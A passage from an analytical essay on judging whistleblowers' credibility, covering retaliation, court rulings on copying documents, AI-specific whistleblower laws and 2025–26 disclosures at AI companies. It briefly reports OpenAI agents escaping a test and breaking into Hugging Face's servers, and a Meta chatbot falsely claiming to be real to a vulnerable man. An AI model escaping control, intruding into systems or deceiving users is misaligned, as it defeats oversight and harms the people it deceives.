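The participants had reason to respond this way. They couldn't see the data, so they were relying on the scientist, and someone who has invented results before may well do it again. Payment is also relevant, but it is weaker evidence than fabrication, so it is surprising that the two did similar damage. The attacks on competence may have had a weak effect because, in the example the researchers print, the charge of sloppiness was only other people's opinion, while an official ethics committee had established the fraud. A detailed report of an engineer's mistakes might do much more harm.

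Barnes and colleagues didn't study insiders, and their participants never saw a document or the scientist's reply. The experiments are therefore most relevant to testimony that reaches the public through a short news report. They suggest that a company can gain nearly as much by mentioning the engineer's lawsuit against it as by finding a fault in her account of the crash tests.

Scanlon's description of B&W as one of Wigand's "victims" is an example of another tactic, which psychologists call DARVO. The accused person denies the act, attacks the accuser and claims to be the one who has suffered. Sarah Harsey and Jennifer Freyd's *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)* (2020) reports two experiments on the tactic, in which a few hundred university students each read fictional accounts of violence between two people. When the accused responded with DARVO, students found the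 victim less believable and more to blame. In the second experiment, students who had first learned about the tactic found the accused less believable than the other students did.

A dispute between an employee and a corporation differs from one between two people, and readers may feel less sympathy for a company that calls itself a victim. But companies can be victims, since insiders do sometimes steal trade secrets or demand money. Teaching people to recognise DARVO could make them too suspicious of an innocent party, who would also deny the charge and object to the accuser. It is useful to check whether the company answers the substance of the charge. B&W's statement that coumarin had never endangered smokers was an answer that a toxicologist could examine, while Scanlon's remark that Wigand was "a habitual liar" didn't address the substance.

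### When the insider's motive matters

Companies are right that some insiders have grievances. An employee who expects to lose her job may make an accusation in the hope of keeping it, and one who is suing for damages gains if the public believes her. Other insiders are sincere but wrong. These possibilities should count for more when listeners have to take the insider's word.

In the earlier invented example, the car-seat engineer's testimony raised the probability of a hidden harm from 10 to 53 per cent. Its likelihood ratio was 10, because such testimony would emerge in 30 per cent of real cover-ups but against only 3 per cent of innocent companies. Suppose the company then proves that it had just refused her a promotion. If 10 per cent of innocent companies would face such testimony from an employee they had passed over, and the 30 per cent stays the same, the ratio falls to 3 and the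 testimony raises the probability to only 25 per cent.

Now suppose the regulator has only the manager's message, which an expert has proved genuine. In the earlier example this gave a ratio of 50 and a probability of about 85 per cent. The engineer's grudge can't have changed what the manager wrote, but it might have made her search harder for something that looks bad. The regulator could therefore raise the chance of a genuine but misleading message from 0.004 to 0.006, which lowers the ratio to about 33 and the probability to about 79 per cent. The grudge lowers the probability by six percentage points here, compared with 28 for her testimony.

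An insider's motive matters more before anyone has authenticated the message she discloses, because an angry employee has a reason to forge one. After that, her motive still matters for anything she says beyond the message itself. If the case depends on her claim that "park it" in the message meant "never reopen it", the company can reasonably ask whether she has a reason to choose the worse meaning.

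### Retaliation and the use of mental health

An employer can also damage an insider's credibility before the public has heard of her. If managers respond to an engineer's complaint with bad appraisals and then dismiss her, a spokesman can later describe her, accurately, as a former employee with a poor record and a grudge. The best test is when the criticism of her work began. Criticism from before she complained is some evidence against her, but if it started the following week, it may be better evidence of retaliation than of poor work.

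*Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Miethe, 1999) found that about two thirds of the American whistleblowers it studied had lost their jobs or retired under pressure. This probably overstates the usual risk, since people who have suffered are easier to find and more willing to take part in such research. The US government's surveys of its own employees have generally found that only a minority of those who reported wrongdoing experienced retaliation. But those surveys include many minor complaints that managers had little reason to suppress. Employees who report something serious and widespread may be in the most danger, because their managers have the most to lose.

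Some employers question the insider's sanity. *Mental Health as a Weapon* (Kate Kenny, Marianna Fotaki and Stacey Scriver, 2019) draws on interviews with whistleblowers whose organisations had used their mental health against them. Retaliation can cause anxiety, sleeplessness and depression, which the employer can then cite as signs that the person was unreliable all along. Distress is common among people who have lost their work and friends, whether or not their allegations are true, so it is very weak evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). An illness is relevant if it affects perception or memory and the person had it at the time of the events.

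The dossier on Wigand lists two weeks of hospital treatment for anger. According to a lawyer close to the case, he had checked into a clinic for four days because he was worried about his drinking. The stay was in the autumn of 1994, more than a year after B&W had fired him, so even the dossier's version would be weak evidence of how well he had understood the company's research while he worked there.

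Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer, complained that supervisors in his Brooklyn precinct were manipulating crime figures. On 31 October 2009, after he left work early, senior officers came to his flat and sent him to a hospital, which held him on a psychiatric ward for six days. Schoolcraft had secretly recorded many of his supervisors' briefings, and a recorder was running when the officers arrived, so even people who doubted his state of mind could hear what his supervisors had said. An internal police investigation later confirmed that the precinct had been mishandling crime reports, and in 2015 the city paid $600,000 to settle his claims against it.

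## What the law lets an insider copy and hand over

Recordings and copied files can protect an insider against the charge that she is lying or ill, but making them exposes her to other risks. Many laws protect the car-seat engineer if she tells a regulator about the buckle, but few make clear whether she may copy the crash-test log first.

Insiders have good reason to want records. In the National Law Review's *What Types of Evidence Does a Whistleblower Lawyer Look For?* (2022), Eva Gunasekera, a whistleblower lawyer, says the Justice Department won't open a fraud investigation on an insider's word alone. Her colleague Renée Brooker advises insiders to speak to an expert before they take anything, because what they may take depends on the kind of case.

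Laws against retaliation bar employers from punishing someone for reporting, but they often protect only lawful acts. One example is the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the US government. Whether the engineer may lawfully copy the log depends on other rules, such as the confidentiality agreement she signed, trade-secret law, and the laws against theft and computer intrusion. If she copies it, the company could dismiss her, sue her for breaking the agreement, or report her to the police. A ruling that protects her from one of these may not protect her from the others.

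### Copying for a lawsuit against the employer

Kathleen Niswander, a claims manager at the Cincinnati Insurance Company, was one of a group of employees suing it for paying women less. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. According to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case Involving an Employee's Disclosure* (2008), she also sent them confidential claim files that contained nothing about discrimination. The company found out when her lawyers passed the files to its lawyers, and it dismissed her in December 2005.

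She sued for retaliation and lost. To decide whether handing over the files was reasonable, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how she had obtained them, whom she gave them to, what they contained, why she produced them, the scope of the company's privacy policy, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. Only the first two even arguably favoured her. PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* (2008) reports that she admitted the files proved nothing about retaliation and were meant to jog her memory of particular incidents, an admission the court considered fatal. She might have been safer writing down what the files reminded her of and leaving the policyholders' details in the office.

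Joyce Quinlan copied far more and won her case. She was the head of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, and believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her because she was a woman. Littler Mendelson (2010), a law firm that advises employers, recounts that she copied more than 1,800 pages from files she could see through her job, many of which listed colleagues' salaries and social security numbers. She gave the copies to her lawyer, although she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

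When her lawyer disclosed the pages during the lawsuit, Curtiss-Wright kept her on and gave her a raise. Several weeks later she copied an appraisal that criticised the man who had got the job. Her lawyer surprised him with it while questioning him under oath, and the company fired her for theft.

The trial judge told the jury that Curtiss-Wright could fire Quinlan for copying the appraisal, but not because her lawyer had used it in the case. The jury decided that the lawyer's use of it was the real reason she was fired. In December 2010 the New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated a judgment of $10,649,117 by a vote of five to two, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma*. The court's test resembles the Sixth Circuit's, but under it courts also consider how much the disclosure disrupts the business and whether the employee had a good reason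 to copy the document instead of requesting it through the court.

Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) calls this test "murky", and Littler Mendelson complains that it permits employees to steal. Littler's complaint seems exaggerated, because the court held that the copying itself was not protected, as Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee* explains. Curtiss-Wright might well have won if it had dismissed Quinlan as soon as it learned of the 1,800 copied pages.

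Both women had access to the documents through their jobs, broke a company policy and gave the papers only to their lawyers. The clearest difference is that the appraisal Quinlan handed over was about the man whose promotion she was challenging, while Niswander's files were about policyholders.

An employee who is protected from dismissal may still be prosecuted. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for the school board in North Bergen, New Jersey, sued it for discrimination in 2009. During the case, her lawyer produced several hundred documents from the board's files. Prosecutors alleged that she had taken 367 confidential student records, 69 of them originals, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges and held that Quinlan's case gave no immunity from criminal law. Saavedra could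 still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records. Justice Albin, dissenting, thought the ruling left people unable to tell in advance which copying was legal.

The majority pointed out that Saavedra could have asked a judge to make the board hand over relevant records. The judge could then have removed the students' names or restricted who saw the records. This is a sensible answer to someone suing over her own treatment, but the car-seat engineer may have no such lawsuit, and asking the company for the log would warn it that someone is looking.

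### Copying too much

Mary Cafasso was the chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a military technology company. She believed the company was hiding new inventions from the US government, which had a right to use them. After she learned she was losing her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She looked only at file names, and testified that when something seemed relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder".

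Within days of Mary Cafasso's departure from General Dynamics C4 Systems, the company sued to get back files she had taken. She then sued the company under the False Claims Act, and it counterclaimed that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in letting insiders break such agreements to expose fraud against the government, but it declined to decide whether to allow this. Even if it did allow it, the court wrote, she would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue her claim. The files she took included other companies' trade secrets, confidential letters to and from lawyers, and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

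Cafasso lost on the company's contract claim and had to pay some of its legal fees. The court accepted that such awards might deter other insiders, but noted that these fees covered only that claim. The thousands of documents she had collected didn't help her prove fraud either. The False Claims Act requires a false claim for government money or property, and the judges observed that she hadn't identified one, despite her access to the company's records. She had also refused to say which of the documents supported her case.

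Other courts have been more generous. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2016) describes cases in which courts refused to enforce confidentiality agreements against insiders reporting fraud, because the False Claims Act requires those insiders to give the government their material evidence. The article goes too far in suggesting that the Ninth Circuit has settled the matter in insiders' favour, since the court left it open in *Cafasso*. Hesch (2015), writing in the *Drake Law Review*, calls the rulings inconsistent and lists the claims that companies bring against employees who copy papers, including breach of contract, libel and malicious prosecution. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a bank that had sued a whistleblowing employee asked the judge to throw out 13 of his defences. The judge granted only part of the request, so the dispute over what the employee could argue continued.

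The Tech Worker Handbook quotes the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman's advice to use "a scalpel, not a hatchet" when gathering documents. One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database, and another faced criminal charges for stealing his boss's password. Employers may also object when an insider takes much less. In 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she wrote a script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her own work email. Google accused her of removing confidential business documents.

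Courts therefore favour insiders who take only a few closely relevant papers, but the company can more easily attack such a selection as unfair. The car-seat engineer might do best to copy the whole crash-test log, because it is a single relevant file and includes the tests in which the buckle held. For everything else, giving the regulator a list of files to demand carries much less legal risk than handing over copies on a memory stick.

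### Going to a newspaper

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides were auditors at Boeing who worked on its compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against accounting fraud at publicly traded companies. In April 2007 a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted them about that work, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Both eventually gave the reporter internal company information, and Courthouse News reports that they also leaked company documents. Boeing investigated and fired them.

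The auditors argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because a newspaper story may cause information to reach Congress or a regulator. This does happen, as Haugen's leak to the *Wall Street Journal* showed. But in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protects disclosures only to federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and the employee's supervisors. The auditors lost because of whom they had told, so the ruling is no evidence that their complaints were wrong. If they had sent the same information to the SEC, this objection would not have applied, though Boeing could still have complained about any copying.

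Federal employees have somewhat more freedom to speak to reporters. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money. No statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, so the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect it.

### Trade secrets and gagging agreements

Trade-secret law gives some protection to an insider who stays away from the press. Since 2016, *Exceptions to prohibitions* (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers criminal charges and civil suits under trade-secret law. It also applies to disclosures in court filings made under seal, which the public can't read. An insider who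 sues over retaliation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal.

The U.S. Code also requires employers to mention this immunity in contracts with employees that cover confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*.

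The immunity covers disclosure but doesn't permit an insider to break into files she has no right to open. It applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company can still try to sue for breach of contract. In an early test, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit because nobody had yet established what he had taken or what he meant to do with it.

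The immunity also requires that the insider suspect a violation of law. If selling a seat with a weak buckle breaks a safety standard, the engineer can take a secret test result to the regulator. If she thinks the seat is dangerous but knows it is legal, she probably can't rely on the immunity.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 in the first case under the rule. It had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC objected to the wording even though it knew of no one the statement had silenced.

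The rule helps an insider speak despite an agreement she has signed, but it doesn't mention copying documents. It covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, and it excludes many confidential communications with lawyers. An employee of an AI company could use it to report that the company had misled investors about the safety of its models, but not to give a newspaper documents showing the same thing, or to report a danger that had nothing to do with securities.

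### The European rules

Under Article 21(3) of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a protected report is not liable for how she acquired or accessed the information, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". According to the preamble, an employee may copy documents she has lawful access to, or take them off the premises, even if under her contract they belong to the employer. The protection can extend to reading a colleague's emails or opening files she doesn't normally use, if this would otherwise raise only a civil or employment matter. Hacking and trespass remain subject to each country's criminal law.

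This is much clearer than the American balancing tests, but the Directive also has limits. The insider must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, that it reveals a breach of the EU laws the Directive covers, and that disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach. The preamble excludes superfluous material, so an employee who copied whole folders, as Cafasso did, could face legal trouble in Europe too. Countries also differ in what they treat as a crime, so a prosecutor in one might call an act theft when a prosecutor in another would treat it as only a breach of contract.

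The Directive normally protects insiders who report to their employer or a public authority. It also protects insiders who go public if those reports have not led to timely action, or if, for example, the public is in imminent danger or there is a risk that someone will destroy the evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a separate test, based on freedom of expression, in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Its most important recent case concerned Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly multinational companies' tax returns. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000 and ordered him to pay PwC a symbolic euro. They held that the documents had revealed too little new information to justify the damage to the firm.

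In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that Halet's conviction had violated his rights. It applied six criteria: whether he had other channels, how much the information mattered to the public, whether he had acted in good faith, whether the information was authentic, what harm the disclosure did, and how severe the punishment was. The majority accepted that Halet had taken the data unlawfully and broken professional secrecy, and counted this against him. But they thought the public interest in how multinationals were taxed outweighed all the harm.

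Nobody disputed that the tax returns were genuine, so Halet met the authenticity criterion easily. The court expects whistleblowers to check, as far as circumstances allow, that their information is accurate and reliable. They don't lose protection merely because it later proves wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it. Someone who discloses from memory can therefore qualify, but she has to show what she did to check her account, and she would have less to show if she had a genuine document.

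*Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) shows that relying on genuine records doesn't always protect an insider from dismissal. Lothar Gawlik, a hospital doctor, saw in electronic patient files that several people had died after receiving morphine, and he reported a colleague to prosecutors for euthanasia. The electronic files were incomplete, and the full paper files, which he could have consulted, would have shown him that the treatment was proper. The hospital dismissed him. The court accepted that he had acted in good faith but upheld the dismissal because he had made a very serious accusation without checking the paper files.

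### The laws written for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to include whistleblower protections specific to AI, according to AIWI. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish certain employees for disclosing serious dangers, or make contracts that prevent such disclosures.

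The whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify. A contractor would not, and an engineer who came across the test results while repairing a server probably wouldn't either.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for instance by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological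 weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who merely feels that the industry is moving too fast would struggle to meet either condition.

California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who discloses the relevant information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or the public. The law protects "disclosing" information and doesn't mention copying it, so a safety researcher who tells the attorney general what a test found is much more clearly protected than one who also sends the files. An older law, section 1102.5 of California's labour code, protects any employee who reports suspected violations of law to the government, which may help employees SB 53 doesn't cover.

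Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Insiders who report an infringement therefore get the Directive's protection for acquiring records as well as for reporting. Contractors, former employees and job applicants can all qualify.

The protection covers only infringements of the Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an insider could report a company for hiding a failed safety test from the European Commission. An insider who believes a lawful project will end in disaster has no infringement to report. It's also unclear how much the Act would protect an employee in San Francisco, because an American court would probably decide whether her employer could dismiss or sue her.

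The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December 2026. As introduced, it would cover current and former employees and contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most for AI because insiders could report such a failure even if it broke no law.

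| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, through the Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Required belief | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach of the Act | Reasonable belief in a violation, security lapse or neglected danger |
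| Protected recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Employer, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company |
| Taking records | Not mentioned | Protected unless acquiring them was a separate crime | No express protection |

The federal bill, like the False Claims Act, protects "lawful" acts, so a court applying it would probably face the same questions about copying that judges faced with Niswander and Cafasso. Congress could settle them by adding a sentence like the Directive's Article 21(3).

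Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 renewed pressure for a federal AI law. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were sponsoring a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and stop companies from deploying models that pose a catastrophic risk. The article doesn't give the bill's title or number, which makes it hard to verify, and doesn't mention whistleblower protection. The testing powers could still help insiders indirectly, because a regulator that can demand test results has less need for an employee to copy them. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

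## AI company disclosures of 2025 and 2026: which rested on records and which on people

Most known insiders at AI companies have gone to journalists, but California's SB 53 doesn't protect those who do. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), summarises 16 disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 in which mostly unnamed people raised concerns about the safety or leadership of these companies. AIWI advises such insiders and puts them in touch with lawyers.

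AIWI chose the 16 cases from public sources, so they are not a random sample and leave out anyone who went quietly to a regulator. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, the group did not ask the companies to confirm its summaries. AIWI also miscounts its own list, reporting six cases about OpenAI and five about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when the list has seven and six.

### Four cases with records, ten with people only

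AIWI doesn't classify its cases by evidence. The table groups them by whether its summaries mention internal records, and the last column lists only responses from public authorities. (Grok is xAI's chatbot, and Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project.)

| Disclosure | Evidence, according to AIWI | Response from authorities, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal records** | | |
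| Meta's rules for chatbots | 200-page internal document | Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries, letter from 44 state attorneys general |
| Sexual content at xAI | Internal documents, more than six former employees | French police raid, criminal investigations |
| Changes to Grok's instructions | Internal code analysis, company legal letter | EU summons, Turkish ban, congressional inquiries |
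| OpenAI's economic research | Internal memo, four people | None listed |
| **Hard to place** | | |
| Sam Altman's alleged lies to OpenAI's board | Over 250 interviews, mention of screenshots | None listed |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics | The subpoenas, named and unnamed people | None listed |
| **People only** | | |
| Child abuse material at xAI | More than 30 workers | Criminal investigations, regulatory action |
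| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI | Eight people | Congressional scrutiny |
| Use of Grok to monitor federal workers | Nearly 20 people | A senator's demand for assurances |
| xAI's Pentagon contract | A former Pentagon official, unnamed analysts | A senator's demand for answers |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Six people | None listed |
| Delays to Stargate | Three people | None listed |
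| OpenAI's search for leakers | One person | None listed |
| End of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Unnamed insiders | None listed |
| Departures of xAI's founders | Current and former staff | None listed |
| Problems with Meta's Llama 4 model | Unnamed engineers | None listed |

By this count, four disclosures included internal records and ten relied only on people. The other two are borderline. In one, AIWI mentions screenshots that OpenAI executives had collected about Altman, the chief executive, but doesn't say whether the reporter saw them. In the other, the subpoenas were documents, but OpenAI had served them on its critics, so no insider had to disclose them.

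Authorities responded in three of the four cases with records and in four of the ten that rested only on people. This doesn't show that the records made the difference. There were so few cases that one different outcome would have cut the first share from 75 to 50 per cent, and the subjects also differed. The three record cases that drew a response were about sexual content or antisemitism, while several of the people-only cases were about departing staff or delayed building work, which authorities have less reason to investigate. AIWI also lists criminal investigations in a people-only case, in which xAI workers described child abuse material without producing documents.

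AIWI also tends to overstate what each story led to. It says those workers' accounts, published in September 2025, triggered a criminal investigation in France. It then lists a French police raid in February 2026 as a consequence of a *Washington Post* story published only days earlier, though police seldom organise a raid that quickly. In the case of Grok's instructions, governments might well have acted without any leaked code, because the chatbot's antisemitic posts were public.

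Some of the accounts that rested only on people could be checked by other means. xAI's workers said that users had asked Grok for child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI, xAI made no reports to the American clearing house for such material in 2024, while other companies filed 67,000 related to AI. That figure comes from outside the company and doesn't depend on any worker's honesty, but it can't show what xAI did about requests in 2025. AIWI's summary makes the testimony look stronger than it was. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025) reports that *Business Insider* interviewed more than 30 workers, and that twelve of them described encountering large amounts of explicit content, including requests for child sexual abuse material.

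Later events can also confirm an anonymous account. In the story about Anthropic, a Pentagon official threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon later did so.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The disclosure of Meta's chatbot rules is the strongest of the cases that rested on records because the company confirmed the document was genuine. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. Outsiders could see what the bots wrote, but they couldn't tell whether Meta's rules allowed it.

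On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, who had worked with Frances Haugen before moving to Reuters, published extracts from an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries his story. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which answers Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training its chatbots. It allowed answers that would "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

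The rules listed "every inch of you is a masterpiece" as part of an acceptable reply to a shirtless eight-year-old, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, and to claim falsely that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, if it added that the claim was untrue. If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless and covering her breasts with her hands, the bot could instead offer one of her holding an enormous fish.

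Meta said it had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. The passages contained worked examples and an age limit, so whoever wrote them had evidently thought about how a chatbot should talk to a child and had not just been careless.

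It is harder to say who else had agreed to the passages. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz stressed that the company actually used the document to train its model. He also said Meta's position was that senior policy staff had never meant to authorise such conversations. Both the approval and Meta's account could be true, since people sometimes approve 200 pages without reading every example. The approvers' emails and comments on earlier drafts would be better evidence of what they knew.

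The document also can't show how often Meta's bots talked to children in this way, though Meta's logs could. It described acceptable answers as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a bot might rarely have given the worst ones. On the same day, Horwitz published the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook with cognitive impairment who suffered a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The bot had told him it was real and given him an address in New York. Those messages are evidence that a Meta bot made romantic advances to a vulnerable adult, but not that bots did the same to children.

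Meta's confirmation meant that Senator Josh Hawley didn't need to find the insider or test the file. The next day he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the company had "acknowledged the veracity of these reports", and told it to preserve its records and hand over documents (Hawley, 2025). His subcommittee would also look into whether Meta had misled people, according to his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025). In September he sent document requests to other AI companies. Zuckerberg declined to testify, and Meta handed over some material, as BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports.

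By the end of August Meta had announced stricter training rules for conversations with teenagers. But it refused to give Reuters the revised document, and Stone said Meta had not changed other passages the reporter had asked about. Senator Schatz's office (2025) complained that it was unclear what the revisions said. The leaked document showed what the old rules permitted, but outsiders could judge the new ones only from Meta's statements and by testing the chatbots.

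### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon released no documents. On 8 September 2026 the 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that they were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

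Coxon probably gave up a lot of money by resigning, which is one reason to believe him. He told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. This makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company. He did keep his OpenAI shares, and his warning could have raised or lowered their value.

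His short time at Anthropic also limits what he could have seen there. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but the article makes clear that the three years cover both companies.

A colleague's agreement probably helped Coxon more. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that he was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". On this point Hubinger is a better witness than Coxon, because he runs the alignment work and still had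 a job to lose.

But Hubinger agreed with only part of what Coxon had written. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", whereas Coxon thought it was acting irresponsibly.

The companies also largely shared Coxon's fears, which is an unusual advantage for an insider. Brown & Williamson called Jeffrey Wigand a liar, but no AI company could easily call Coxon one for saying that its staff feared a catastrophe. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, so the companies' agreement is weaker evidence than a car-seat maker's admission that its buckle opens. It is still good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

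None of this fully explains why Coxon's post spread so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had issued much the same warning before. The timing was different because OpenAI had revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI, compares the public mood to a powder keg and adds that "fear sells". The Boeing messages also appeared when readers already knew about two crashes. The size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right, though the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to believe that developers can lose control of their systems.

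### What critics wanted from Coxon

Forlini complained that Coxon had given no screenshots, emails or specific examples, which left regulators with nothing to act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he hadn't revealed any non-public information about wrongdoing.

How fair this criticism is depends on which of Coxon's claims it addresses. He said that people at AI companies fear human extinction. Documents could have supported this claim, but colleagues speaking under their own names supported it just as well.

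The critics have a stronger case against his charge that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. To assess that judgement, a listener needs to know what the companies did and what Coxon thinks a responsible company would have done instead. He had few examples of irresponsible behaviour to offer about Anthropic, since he told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety. He mostly objected that the company was in the race, which was public knowledge. Someone could accept all his facts and still conclude, as Hubinger apparently did, that it is better to stay and work on the problem.

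No document could prove his forecast that extinction might happen by 2030, because a future event has left no traces, unlike a buckle that opened in a test. Facts about the present and the forecaster's past successes can still support it. Insiders know more of the relevant facts because they see unreleased models and test results. Records of those tests would have let other experts judge the forecast for themselves.

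Coxon's decision to give up his shares is much better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of researchers in his position would come to fear a catastrophe if the danger were real, and 30 per cent would even if it weren't. His fear then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a listener's probability that the danger is real from 10 to about 18 per cent. Giving up his shares rules out that he was pretending, but the researchers who would be afraid without a real danger are sincere too. Hubinger's agreement adds less than a second independent opinion would, because he works at the same company and has probably heard the same arguments.

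Insiders have been sincere and wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. One failed forecast, told from memory, is weak evidence about Coxon's, but it shows why access to a laboratory isn't enough to make an insider's forecast reliable.

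### The hearing in New York

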